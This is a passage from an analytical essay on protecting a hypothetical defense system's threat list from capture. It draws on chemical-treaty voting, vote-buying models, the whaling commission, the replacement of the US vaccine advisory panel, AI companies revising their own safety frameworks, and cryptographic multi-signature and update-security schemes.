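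Adding a chemical to Annex III requires consensus, but three-quarters of the parties voting can amend the treaty itself. The proposal took advantage of this oddity, since its sponsors needed less support to create a new list than to add one chemical to the existing list. China objected that the proposal really amended Annex III and so needed consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia argued that the sponsors had changed the text too much since circulating it and would have to submit it again six months before a later meeting.

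Much of the dispute was over procedure. The parties spent two days arguing about who should chair the working group. On the last day, Nigeria called for a vote, and Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to hold one. Each appeal went to a secret ballot, and the president won them by 90 and 95 votes out of 141. China then moved to close the debate without a vote. The parties voted on the amendment about six hours after the episode began, and 92 of the 132 present and voting supported it.

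The proposal received 92 votes in favor and 40 against, seven short of the 99 needed for a three-quarters majority. It would have passed if seven opponents had changed sides. If none did, it needed 28 more votes in favor, because each additional vote also raises the number required. Only 33 of the treaty's 165 parties had not voted.

No more than seven parties had objected to any one chemical, yet 40 voted to keep the rule that let those few block it. The ballot was secret, so nobody can be certain who the 40 were or why they voted that way. Thirty countries, including Japan, had asked to postpone the question. Two of the thirty, Kenya and Lesotho, had co-sponsored the 2016 proposal. Some opponents said two lists would be confusing. Others may have wanted to keep a veto in case the experts recommended listing one of their own exports.

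India defended the outcome by arguing that the 40 countries represented more than half the world's population. This was a fair objection to giving every state one vote, since three-quarters of the states can contain a minority of the people. But consensus doesn't weigh population either, and it would have let the smallest of the 40 alone block the other 164 parties.

### Chlorpyrifos and the price of agreement

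At their joint meetings in 2025, the parties to both treaties considered chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to harm to brain development. On May 4, Stockholm's parties agreed to eliminate it. Four days later, Rotterdam's parties failed to agree on the much milder step of adding it to Annex III and put it on the agenda for their next meeting. Russia disputed that it met the criteria. According to the draft report of the Rotterdam Convention (2025), other opponents wanted more evidence of harm or worried about the effect on crops such as bananas, rice and maize. Some countries that still used chlorpyrifos supported the listing.

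Stockholm's parties reached agreement on chlorpyrifos without having to vote, by granting exemptions for particular combinations of crop and pest and for controlling locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, and termites and wood borers in building foundations. The expert committee had already considered which exemptions were necessary and had not supported many that countries requested. At the same meeting, the parties listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, with exemptions ranging from conveyor belts in coal mines to paint for ammunition, some lasting until 2041. One delegate complained to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that such requests "bypassed rigorous review". The European Union asked countries to stop making these requests, although it had itself sought exemptions for defense uses.

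A majority rule may encourage this kind of bargaining. A country that expects to lose a vote has good reason to trade its objection for an exemption, and the majority has good reason to agree, because the outvoted country could otherwise opt out of the listing. Rotterdam's parties had less to trade, because a listing there does not ban any uses and so leaves nothing to exempt.

In the one Stockholm vote in 2015, however, the parties exempted pentachlorophenol for utility poles and cross-arms but refused India's request to allow it in fiberboard and particle board for at least ten more years, as *UN Negotiators Eschew Consensus to Ban Toxic Chemical, Adopt E-Waste Guidelines* (2015) reported. So a majority that is willing to vote can refuse exemptions. The long list of exemptions for chlorpyrifos seems to have come from the effort to avoid a vote, though one vote is not much evidence.

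Stockholm's listing, even with exemptions, was still better than no listing for anyone who wanted less chlorpyrifos used, because ending any use reduces the total. An exemption in a planetary defense could do far more harm, because a single release of an exempted weapon might be enough to cause the catastrophe the defense is meant to prevent.

### Reopening an entry for aircraft

In 2025, Stockholm's parties also weakened their entry for UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from ultraviolet light, two years after adopting it. During the expert review, the airline industry had assured the experts that it was already switching to alternatives in sealing tapes and adhesives. This proved wrong when, after the parties had agreed to eliminate UV-328, the chemical turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained only eight or nine grams, but accepting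 delivery could have put a country in breach of the treaty.

Ethiopia asked for an exemption. Delegates worried that granting it would encourage companies to ignore the expert review and seek exemptions later. They eventually granted it, but only for certain aircraft uses and until the end of 2030 at the latest, and they required annual reports from countries that used it. They also strongly urged one another not to add exemptions this way again, though countries can still try to do so.

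This looks like an honest request to weaken an entry because the original review relied on bad information. Refusing it might not have kept the entry strong, because several countries had already opted out of the whole UV-328 entry over the aircraft problem, which also freed them from its limits on every other use. A narrow exemption could bring them back. Under Rotterdam's rule, a single party could have blocked this correction, because changes to existing entries also require consensus.

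### Other differences between the treaties

Rotterdam's consensus rule has made listing slow and selective but has not stopped it. Allan and colleagues count 15 chemicals that Rotterdam's parties added in the 17 years to 2023. Two more followed in 2025, and eight were still waiting, so the parties have eventually listed about two-thirds of the chemicals. At recent meetings, Stockholm listed all three chemicals proposed in 2023 and all three in 2025, while Rotterdam listed one of seven and then two of ten. These success rates overstate the effect of the voting rule, because a chemical that fails at Rotterdam returns at the next meeting and counts as a failure again.

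Factors other than voting explain some of the remaining difference. Most of Stockholm's first twelve chemicals were already out of use, and because its pollutants cross borders, countries have a direct interest in what their neighbors do. Rotterdam covers products that many countries still sell or depend on. Its experts judge whether national bans and restrictions meet set criteria but do not reassess the risks, which makes their recommendations easier to attack. Brazil complained in 2025 that some of the underlying national decisions were of poor quality. Stockholm, unlike Rotterdam, also has a funding mechanism to help poorer countries comply. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, set aside $413 million to support Stockholm in its latest funding round.

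But differences between the chemicals cannot explain what happened to chlorpyrifos. The difference in duties, at least as written, cannot explain it either, because the parties accepted the stricter duty and rejected the lighter one.

Stockholm's parties have never agreed on a rule that would let a majority settle ordinary decisions, so those still need consensus. That includes adopting a procedure for handling countries that fail to comply. The parties considered one from their first meeting in 2005 but adopted it only in 2023, in a form that can help countries but not penalize them. Largely the same governments were adding chemicals to the list throughout that period. Compliance is a harder subject because any member might be accused, but the long delay suggests that Stockholm's parties are not simply more agreeable than Rotterdam's.

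The right to opt out is the hardest difference to ignore when applying these results to a planetary defense. Letting a majority override a country is workable under Stockholm partly because that country can keep using the chemical at home. The shield's members could not allow this. If one state opted out of the entry on self-replicating devices, it could build them legally, and they would spread beyond its border. A three-quarters vote would therefore have to bind the outvoted states, which would have much more reason to resist such a rule than India had in 2015.

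## Who holds the votes: bought members, packed bodies and replaced reviewers

A six-of-nine rule guarantees only that six members voted for a change. It doesn't stop an adversary from paying those six, adding members until six friendly votes are easy to find, or persuading whoever appoints the members to replace them. The capture model gave each member a fixed chance p of corruption, but a real adversary would decide how much to spend and on whom. Economists who have modeled these decisions find that buying the votes can cost several times what the opposition is willing to spend, or almost nothing.

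### Paying for more votes than the rule requires

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a vote in which one buyer wants a proposal to pass and a rival wants it to fail. The first buyer makes offers to the voters, and the rival then gets a last chance to win them back. In this model, paying a bare majority is generally not the cheapest way for the first buyer to win.

*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) gives an example in which a buyer needs two of three votes to change the status quo, and a rival pays voters to keep it. The voters very slightly prefer the status quo, so they side with the rival if both offer the same amount. The rival will spend at most 2, and all offers are in whole units. If the buyer pays only two voters, the rival has to win back just one of them, so each must get 3, for a total of 6. If the buyer pays all three,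 the rival has to win back two. Offers of 2, 2 and 1 are then enough, because even the cheapest pair would cost the rival 3. Paying the extra voter therefore lowers the buyer's total from 6 to 5.

The saving is larger with seven voters and a rival willing to spend 12. Buying a bare majority of four would cost 52, because the rival would need to win back only one of them, so each must be too expensive for the rival. Buying five voters would cost 34, six would cost 28, and all seven only 25. The rival cannot win at these prices, so it offers nothing, and an observer would see a lopsided vote with no sign of competing bids.

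The same reasoning applies to the nine members and their list. Assume that they don't care about the amendment, that money is divisible, and that the rival, perhaps a government that wants the list kept strong, will spend up to R. A buyer who pays m members to pass an amendment requiring k votes forces the rival to win back m − k + 1 of them. Each member must therefore receive R/(m − k + 1), and the total is

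$$\frac{mR}{m-k+1}$$

Under the six-vote rule, this comes to 6R for six members but only 2.25R for all nine. To find the cost of a blockade, replace k with the size of the blocking minority. Paying all nine is the cheapest method in every case except a blockade under unanimity, where paying any number of members costs at least R and paying all nine costs exactly R:

| Votes required | Cost of passing a weakening amendment | Cost of blocking a strengthening amendment |
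|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8R | 1.8R |
| 6 | 2.25R | 1.5R |
| 7 | 3R | 1.29R |
| 8 | 4.5R | 1.13R |
| 9 | 9R | R |

The tradeoff runs in the same direction as before, but the threshold matters much less. Going from six votes to seven made a harmful amendment about 21 times less likely to pass in the probability model, but here it makes buying one only a third more expensive. Most of the protection comes from R, the amount someone is willing to spend defending the list. If nobody is willing to spend anything, indifferent members can be bought for almost nothing.

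Members who oppose a proposal on principle cost more to buy. If each of the seven voters in the earlier example dislikes the proposal enough to want 19.5 in compensation, buying the vote costs at least 128 instead of 25. The buyer then does best to pay only four voters, because each additional one would also need the 19.5.

Critics have objected to the assumption that the buyers move in turn, because nothing stops a rival from approaching the members at the same time. Fehrler and Schneider tested both versions on students in Zurich, who played the buyers while a computer played the voters. The students bought supermajorities and mostly adjusted the number of bribes in the direction the theory predicts, though the exact numbers often differed from the predictions. The predictions were less accurate when both buyers moved at once. This is decent evidence that people can find the strategy, but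 it can't show how real committee members respond to bribes.

### Bribes that nobody collects

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, members care how they themselves vote. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) assumes instead that members care only about the result, and finds that they can be far cheaper to bribe.

His example is a developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbors at a terrible price. Two of the three must agree, and the sale would cost each of them, say, $1,000. The developer promises each neighbor one cent for voting yes, plus $1,000 if that vote turns out to decide the result. Each neighbor then faces these payoffs:

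| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | Gain of 1 cent |
| One yes, one no | $0 | Gain of 1 cent, after the bribe covers the loss |
| Both yes | Loss of $1,000 | Loss of $1,000, less 1 cent |

Voting yes is better by a cent in every row, so all three vote yes. Any two yes votes would have been enough to approve the sale, so no single vote was decisive and the developer owes nobody the $1,000. The developer has paid three cents for a decision that costs the neighbors $3,000. Talking beforehand would not help them, because each would still gain a cent by breaking a promise to vote no.

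Dal Bó shows that the trick works for a committee of any size and under any rule short of unanimity. With nine members and an eight-vote rule, all nine would vote for a harmful exemption, and none of them could have stopped it alone. Under unanimity every vote is decisive, so the adversary would have to compensate all nine in full. But unanimity also makes blocking a proposal almost free. The adversary can make two members the same offer for voting no. Both vote no, and since either vote would have been enough, neither is decisive and the adversary pays two cents.

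A briber would seldom find these conditions. The buyer has to see how each member voted, and members have to believe that someone offering illegal payments would actually pay the large sum. Dal Bó suggests that a long-lived buyer, such as a big corporation facing successive legislatures, might build a reputation for paying. A state might do the same. If the buyer can pay only for individual yes votes, or only for the overall result, the price in the example rises to about $2,000, enough to compensate two of the three neighbors.

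The price also rises if members dislike casting a bad vote, whether from conscience or from fear of the people they represent. If it takes $100 to overcome each neighbor's dislike, the developer must spend $300 instead of three cents. Even a mild dislike therefore makes a committee much more expensive to buy, though $300 is still a bargain for the developer.

Another defense is to let members change the voting rule after they hear the offers. Dal Bó adds a secret vote on whether to require unanimity for the developer's proposal. The developer must pay $3,000 to compensate all three neighbors if any one of them can trigger the change, $2,000 if two must agree to it, and $1,000 if all three must. The first version protects best, but Dal Bó points out that it amounts to giving every member a veto. On a threat-list body, one captured member could use that veto to block any addition, unless the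 founders limited it to amendments that weaken the list.

In both models, a large majority is poor evidence of honesty, because the cheapest way to buy a decision often produces a large majority. The buyer in both models also has to influence members who hold their seats for other reasons. But an adversary can buy some votes outright, such as those that come with the tokens that govern the lending platform Compound.

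### The International Whaling Commission

Governments can also gain votes by recruiting new members. The International Whaling Commission keeps a list, called the Schedule, of the species, waters and catches that are off limits to whalers. Under the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), any government can join by notifying the United States in writing, and each member has one vote. Changing the Schedule requires three-quarters of the votes cast, while a simple majority decides most other matters. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) puts the requirement for major decisions at two-thirds, but the treaty's figure for Schedule changes is three-quarters.

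A high voting threshold protects much less when anyone can enlarge the body. Suppose the shield's nine-member body kept a two-thirds rule and admitted any state that applied. Even if all nine original members stayed honest, an adversary could block every amendment by bringing in five friendly states and pass anything by bringing in eighteen.

The commission's early members all had commercial whaling interests. Membership then grew from 17 in 1978 to almost 40 in 1982, according to Ray Gambell, the commission's secretary at the time, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Many of the new members, including landlocked Austria and Switzerland, opposed whaling. In 1982, the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, for a moratorium on all commercial whaling. Two of the abstainers could have defeated the moratorium by voting no.

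Dippel notes that attitudes among existing members were also changing, so the newcomers did not do this alone. The states that packed the commission were not the ones it restrained, so this was not capture in the sense used for the shield. The whaling countries could still complain that outsiders had taken over a treaty whose stated purpose included "the orderly development of the whaling industry".

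Japan wanted the moratorium lifted, which also required a three-quarters majority. Its spokesman Joji Morishita told The Christian Science Monitor in 2000 that Japan could bring in new countries or change its opponents' minds, and that the second was very difficult. Membership rose from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006, and the poorer countries that joined, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali, mostly voted with Japan. Some older members changed sides. Antigua and Barbuda rarely voted with Japan in 1995 but did so on every vote two years later. Wealthier countries joined the other side over the same period, and Britain reportedly recruited many of them.

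By 2005, Japan's bloc consisted of Japan, Norway, Iceland and 25 countries that received foreign aid. In a commission of 70, changing the Schedule takes 53 votes and blocking a change takes 18, so neither side could amend it without votes from the other. The most the bloc achieved was a declaration criticizing the whaling moratorium. It passed in 2006 by a simple majority and did not change the Schedule.

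#### Aid before and after joining

The accusation that Japan bought these votes became prominent in 2000, when Dominica's fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned over the country's vote on a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Pacific. Martin said that Dominica had decided to abstain, but that the prime minister gave in after Japan threatened to withdraw funding for two fish-processing plants. Dominica's whaling commissioner, Lloyd Pascal, denied this and accused Martin of being in the pocket of environmental groups.

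Japan denied buying votes. Morishita said that Japan gave aid to at least 150 countries, and that all of them would support it at the commission if the charge were true. Another official, Masayuki Komatsu, made a similar argument in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002). He compared India, which opposed whaling and had received about $7 billion in Japanese aid, with St. Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported whaling and had received $31 million.

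These totals are misleading because India had about a billion people and St. Vincent little more than 100,000. Per person, St. Vincent had received around forty times as much. But small countries often receive more aid per person from all donors, so this doesn't prove the accusation either. A better test is whether a country's aid changes when its voting does.

Dippel ran that test on the commission's voting records from 1991 to 2006. He counted a country as voting with the pro-whaling bloc in any year it agreed with Japan on more than 75% of proposals. He used a triple difference, which combines three comparisons: the same country before and after it changed its position, countries that changed against countries that did not, and aid from Japan against aid from the United States, Britain and France, which all opposed whaling. Anything that attracted more aid from every donor, such as a country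 opening up to the world, would not be mistaken for a reward from Japan.

Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person in the year after a country joined the pro-whaling bloc and by another $9 the year after that, then stayed about $18 higher. Japan's aid to all recipient countries averaged about $7 per person. Aid from the three opposing donors fell by about $15 in the first year and ended up about $19 lower.

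The $18 figure is fairly convincing, because Japanese aid changed only after countries joined. The $19 figure is harder to interpret, because aid from the opposing donors had already been falling. Those donors may have been punishing countries for siding with Japan, but countries that were losing Western aid may also have looked for a new patron. Dippel found some evidence of punishment beyond the earlier trend but could not say how much. *Multilateralism cursed by bilateralism*, a separate study of Japanese aid from 1973 to 2005, found that Japan set aside some of its usual aid principles where the whaling commission was concerned.

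This evidence suggests that a vote could be bought for little money, though it doesn't prove that any government agreed to sell one. Small Caribbean islands account for much of Dippel's result on Japan, and for an island of 100,000 people, $18 per person is $1.8 million a year. A country with no whalers has little reason to refuse, much like the indifferent members in Groseclose and Snyder's model. Many states would see just as little at stake in a technical exemption to a list of forbidden replicators.

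Japan eventually gave up on amending the list. It left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Replacing the vaccine advisers

A closed body can be just as easy to pack if one person appoints its members. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines people should get, and its votes influence what insurers must cover. Withdrawing a recommendation resembles a weakening amendment because it removes a disease from the list of those the country routinely defends against.

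In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the committee and began appointing replacements. He said conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed every member, 13 of them in 2024, which would have kept the new administration from appointing a majority until 2028. Kennedy's opponents say the committee was captured when he, an opponent of vaccines, chose the people who would evaluate them.

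That same month, the new members voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In December, they voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby, keeping the recommendation for babies whose mothers had the virus or had not been tested. The CDC had also recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases. In January 2026, it cut that number to 11 without a committee vote.

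The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal district court halted the new childhood schedule and suspended Kennedy's appointments (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026). The government asked for a faster appeal, but the medical groups replied that the government itself had stalled the process for months (Law360, *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*).

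The appeals court in Boston heard the case on October 6, 2026. The government argued that ACIP could not meet, because the judge might block any new appointees too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The appeals judges had doubts about the order, and one judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Whatever they decide, the lawsuit has shown that a court can stop a packed committee, but this leaves no working committee to recommend new vaccines.

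The voting rule can't show which panel was captured, because the old and new members both decided by majority vote. The committee could have examined Kennedy's complaint about conflicts of interest member by member, since its rules already required members to disclose financial interests and stay out of votes that affected them. By dismissing everyone, Kennedy avoided having to show which members were compromised. His complaint about the 2024 appointments is stronger, because if one administration can fill 13 of 17 seats in a year, the appointments are poorly staggered, whichever party benefits.

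One official could replace every voter at once, which is the important fact for a threat list. An adversary could have used that power to remove an honest panel as easily as an honest reformer could have used it to remove a corrupt one. Requiring 13 votes of 17, or even all 17, would not have limited that power.

### Companies that amend their own limits

If the party that a threat list restrains is also the body that amends it, nobody has to bribe or replace that body. Some AI companies, for example, publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities a model might have and the precautions the company will take if it finds them. These frameworks are small threat lists, and the company that has to follow one can also rewrite it.

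Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without government help. It replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

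OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including a model's power to persuade people. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and tracked only risks that met certain criteria, among them severe harm that was either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as forbidding the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. In 2024, persuasion had been the only category in which OpenAI rated GPT-4o above low risk. But the rating was medium, which allowed release under the old framework, so the change did not remove any restriction on that model.

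Both companies may have been right. A pause by one developer does little good if its rivals carry on, and a framework for catastrophes may not be the best place to handle propaganda. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when rivals were close behind. This is dynamic inconsistency again, and outsiders deciding how far to rely on the next such promise have to expect that the company will find good reasons to drop it too.

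When a company moves an entry from a formal framework into ordinary product policy, as OpenAI did, the protection may be just as strong on the day of the move, but the company can then weaken it with less notice. A threat-list body should therefore treat moving an entry to a less formal list as a weakening amendment, even when the petitioner says that nothing will change.

Anthropic's board approved changes to its policy after consulting a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company. This is a stronger check than a chief executive acting alone, but consultation didn't give the trust a veto. A stronger arrangement would require outsiders to approve any removal from the threat list. They would need access to confidential tests, and because they would probably know less than the company's staff, they might refuse justified changes.

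### What it costs to protect the membership

*Closed membership* would have prevented both recruitment drives at the whaling commission, but it would also have left the Schedule under the control of the countries that hunted whales. A body that fixes its membership at the start preserves its founders' interests, and everyone else must live with its decisions without a vote. A compromise is to admit new members but make them wait several years before voting. With a five-year wait, the countries that joined between 1978 and 1982 could not have voted for the moratorium in 1982. Whether that would have been a safeguard or a harmful delay depends on one's view of whaling, but the rule would equally have delayed votes from states that joined later to support Japan.

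*Staggered terms* protect against an adversary who gains control of appointments. If the nine members serve nine-year terms and one seat opens each year, a hostile appointer needs six years to fill the six seats that can pass an exemption, but only four to fill enough for a blockade. Overlapping terms did not protect ACIP's members because the secretary could dismiss them early. Members therefore need protection against dismissal. Because this would also protect a member who has taken a bribe, somebody other than the appointer must be able to remove members for proven misconduct. Even then, a captured member might keep voting for years before anyone could prove the misconduct.

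*Several appointing authorities* make it harder to pack the body through one official. If three authorities appoint three members each, an adversary who controls one authority can neither pass nor block an amendment under the six-vote rule. Raising the threshold to seven votes would give each authority a veto through its three members. The founders would therefore have to choose the threshold and the distribution of seats together.

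Dividing appointments also lets each authority leave its seats empty. If one of the three refuses to appoint anyone, six members remain, and the six-vote rule requires unanimity. Basing the threshold on occupied seats would fix this, but an adversary could then lower it by keeping honest members off the body. A safer rule would let existing members stay until they are replaced, though an authority that liked its current members could then keep them indefinitely.

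*Secret ballots* work against the almost costless bribes in Dal Bó's model, because a buyer who cannot see individual votes cannot tell whose vote was decisive. They also make it harder to punish a member for defying a threat. But the public cannot see the votes either, so when a bad amendment passes, it cannot tell the corrupt members from the honest ones and can only replace all of them or none. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless public pressure on individual members is strong and well informed.

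Japan, which was accused of buying votes at the whaling commission, proposed secret ballots at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. Dippel thought secret ballots might have made votes cheaper to buy, even though Japan would have found it harder to check how members had voted. Polling suggested that people in most of the countries voting with Japan did not support whaling, so their governments may have wanted compensation for voting for it publicly.

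Members of a threat-list body would often base their votes on secret intelligence that the public could not judge. By Dal Bó's reasoning, this favors a secret ballot. But the members' governments would want to know how they had voted. Being able to check an appointee's vote would let a government make sure the member had not sold it. It would also let the government sell the vote.

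## Multi-party keys: making a change impossible without several signatures

An adversary who cannot bribe or replace the nine members may still be able to bypass them. After a vote, an official records the result, a technician edits the file and a network delivers it to the shield's machines. Someone at any of these steps could install a list that the members never approved. Officials can also skip the vote, as the CDC did in January 2026 when it cut the childhood vaccine schedule.

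A *multi-party key* removes these intermediaries by having the machines check the members' approval directly. Each member holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. To approve a new list, a member uses the private key and the list's text to calculate a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits that exact text, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. The builders store all nine public keys in every machine. A machine that receives a new list counts the valid signatures on it and keeps the old list if there are fewer than six.

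The anonymity network Tor already protects a list this way. Tor hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteer-run computers called relays, which the users' software finds from a list. An attacker who could substitute a list of their own relays could unmask every user. Tor's software accepts a list only if a majority of nine servers, called directory authorities, have signed it, as *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) explains. Removing a suspicious relay also takes a majority of the authorities, which was five of eight when *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) described the rule.

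Automatic checking removes the safeguard of an official who can refuse to carry out a vote that looks corrupt or insane. If six members signed an amendment deleting "artificial" from the first entry, the machines would start destroying soil bacteria. The check also depends on how well the builders protect the nine stored public keys, because anyone who could replace them with their own could sign any amendment.

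### Splitting one key among several people

With nine separate keys, replacing a member means updating every machine. The founders could instead give the whole body a single key, split so that any six members can use it but fewer cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in his 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*.

A small version splits the secret number 7 among three members so that any two can recover it. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11, much as a clock keeps only the remainder after division by 12. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line that starts at the secret:

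$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

Each member receives one point on the line. Member 1 gets f(1) = 10, member 2 gets f(2) = 13 mod 11 = 2, and member 3 gets f(3) = 16 mod 11 = 5.

If members 1 and 2 compare shares, they see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step. That is a change of −8, which is the same as 3 in this arithmetic. Subtracting 3 from 10 takes them back one step to the secret, 7. Member 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because a share of 10 fits all eleven possible values. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. More computing power would not help member 1 narrow them down.

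For six of nine, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5 \pmod{p}$$

Here s is the secret and p is a prime far too large for anyone to try every possibility. Six points determine the curve, but with only five, every value of s is equally likely.

Shamir's method protects the key only while it is in pieces. To sign an amendment, six members would have to combine their shares on some computer, which would then hold the whole key. Anyone who controlled that computer could copy the key and sign future amendments alone, as could the dealer who split the key.

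### Signing without assembling the key

*Threshold signatures* solve both problems. The members can create their shares jointly, so no dealer ever knows the secret, and each can calculate one piece of a signature without revealing their share.

This works because the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. For members 1 and 3 in the small example, the weights are 7 and 5:

$$7 \cdot 10 + 5 \cdot 5 = 95 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$$

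The weights depend only on which members take part, so they don't need to be secret. In a common family of schemes named after Claus Schnorr, a signature has the form r + e·s. The number e is computed from the text and some public data, s is the secret key, and r is a random number that hides the key and must be used only once.

Suppose e is 4. Member 1 picks the random number 3 and sends 3 + 4·7·10 = 283, which leaves 8 when divided by 11. Member 3 picks 6 and sends 6 + 4·5·5 = 106, which leaves 7. The two remainders add up to 15, which leaves 4. Someone who knew the whole key, 7, and used r = 3 + 6 = 9 would get 9 + 4·7 = 37, which also leaves 4. The members have therefore produced the body's signature without any computer holding the whole key. Real schemes use numbers about 77 digits long and take extra steps against a member who chooses a random number after seeing everyone else's.

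The finished signature usually doesn't show which members took part, so it has much the same benefits and drawbacks as a secret ballot. Separate signatures leave a record of who approved each change.

A split key also makes it harder to take away a corrupt member's power to sign. The remaining members can issue new shares without changing the machines, but the old shares can still be combined into the same key. Six former members who secretly kept theirs could sign amendments years after leaving office. With separate keys, the machines can stop accepting a former member's signature. A body that expects infiltrators is probably better off with separate keys, even though they take more work to maintain.

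### Old lists and freeze attacks

Valid signatures prove that the members approved a list, but not that the list is current. Last year's list still has six valid signatures. If the members have since added a new replicator, its designer can defeat the addition by keeping the updated list from reaching the machines.

Software companies face the same problem when they send out security fixes. The Update Framework, a widely used design for distributing software safely, addresses several versions of it. The Update Framework's *Security* describes a *rollback attack*, in which an attacker supplies files older than those a computer has already seen, and an *indefinite freeze attack*, in which the attacker keeps supplying the same files so that the computer never detects new ones. An attacker could use a freeze attack to keep amendments to a threat list from taking effect without needing any votes.

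The framework divides the work of signing among four roles, which The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* sets out. They translate readily to a threat list:

| Role | What it signs in a software system | What it would sign for a threat list |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and number of signatures required for each role | Who may amend the list, and how many must agree |
| Targets | The size and digital fingerprint of each file | The entries |
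| Snapshot | The current version of each targets document | Which versions of the list's parts belong together |
| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the current snapshot | A frequent statement that this is still the newest list |

The snapshot role prevents an attacker from combining documents from different dates, such as this year's exemptions with last year's narrower entries. The targets role can delegate part of its work, so a group of biologists could sign entries on pathogens but not those on replicators.

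All four documents expire, the timestamp soonest, so a computer that stops receiving fresh timestamps can tell that someone may be withholding updates. Because the timestamp must be signed so often, its key has to be kept on a computer connected to the internet, where it is easier to steal. But a thief could use that key only to pass off an old list as current until the other documents expired, not to write a new one. The more powerful root keys can stay offline.

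*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular renewals "heartbeats" and describes them as the framework's most controversial part because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat may be narrow for most software, but an adversary of a planetary defense might need to delay only one addition to the threat list.

Expiry dates reveal a freeze but do not end it, and The Update Framework leaves the response to errors up to each system. If the shield's machines stopped enforcing an expired list, an adversary could disarm them by jamming their communications. The machines should therefore raise an alarm and keep enforcing the old list. They would still miss the new replicator until someone restored contact, and they might keep destroying something that the members had since removed from the list.

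In a *fast-forward attack*, someone with brief access to the keys blocks updates long after that access ends. The attacker signs a document with an enormous version number, so computers reject every genuine update as out of date. If version numbers have a maximum, the attacker can use it, and no later update can ever have a higher number.

### When key holders fail together

Requiring several signatures protects the list only if the key holders do not all fail at once. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, analyzed a real case of this problem in rollups. These are secondary networks on Ethereum that process transactions in bulk and use an automatic proof system to show that the results are correct. Because the proof software may contain bugs, many rollups have a security council that can overrule it.

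*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) compares three arrangements. In the first, any four of seven council members can overrule the proofs at any time, and in the second, any six of eight can. In the third, the council has a say only when there is provably a bug. In the model, each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing wrong things and failing to sign right ones.

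Under these assumptions, the four-of-seven council fails 0.27% of the time. Six of eight members are broken only 0.0023% of the time, but there is a 3.8% chance that at least three are, and the council then cannot correct a faulty proof. If q is the chance that the proof system fails, the second arrangement fails with probability

$$0.0381\,q + 0.000023$$

and the third with probability q. The four-of-seven council is therefore best if the proof system fails more than about 7% of the time, and having no council is best if it fails less than about 0.0024% of the time. Anywhere between, six of eight is best. Founders who let Drexler's automated laboratories write the threat list would face the same choice about whether people should be able to overrule the result.

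Buterin warns that real council members are not independent. They can collude, or someone can coerce or hack them all in the same way, which he calls "common mode failures". In such a *common-cause failure*, one event compromises several key holders at once. Rollups in the second arrangement must have at least three council members from outside the main organization, enough to block a decision, but Buterin considers this safeguard far from perfect.

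Even a small chance of a common-cause failure changes the results a great deal. With no such failures, the rollup is better off without a council only if the proof system's failure rate is below 0.0024%. If a common cause has a 1% chance of breaking the whole six-of-eight council, that cutoff rises to about 1%.

The same adjustment applies to the nine members. If c is the chance of an event that compromises everyone, a harmful weakening amendment passes with probability

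$$c + (1-c)\,P_{\text{pass}}$$

where P_pass is the earlier result for independent members. With c at 1%, the risk is 1.09% under a five-vote rule and 1.0003% under a seven-vote rule. The stricter rule used to make a harmful amendment about 300 times less likely to pass, but now it reduces the risk by less than a tenth. It still makes blockades far more common, raising the chance that a needed addition fails from 1.09% to 6.2%. Cutting c from 1% to 0.1% would make the list safer than any increase in the threshold could.

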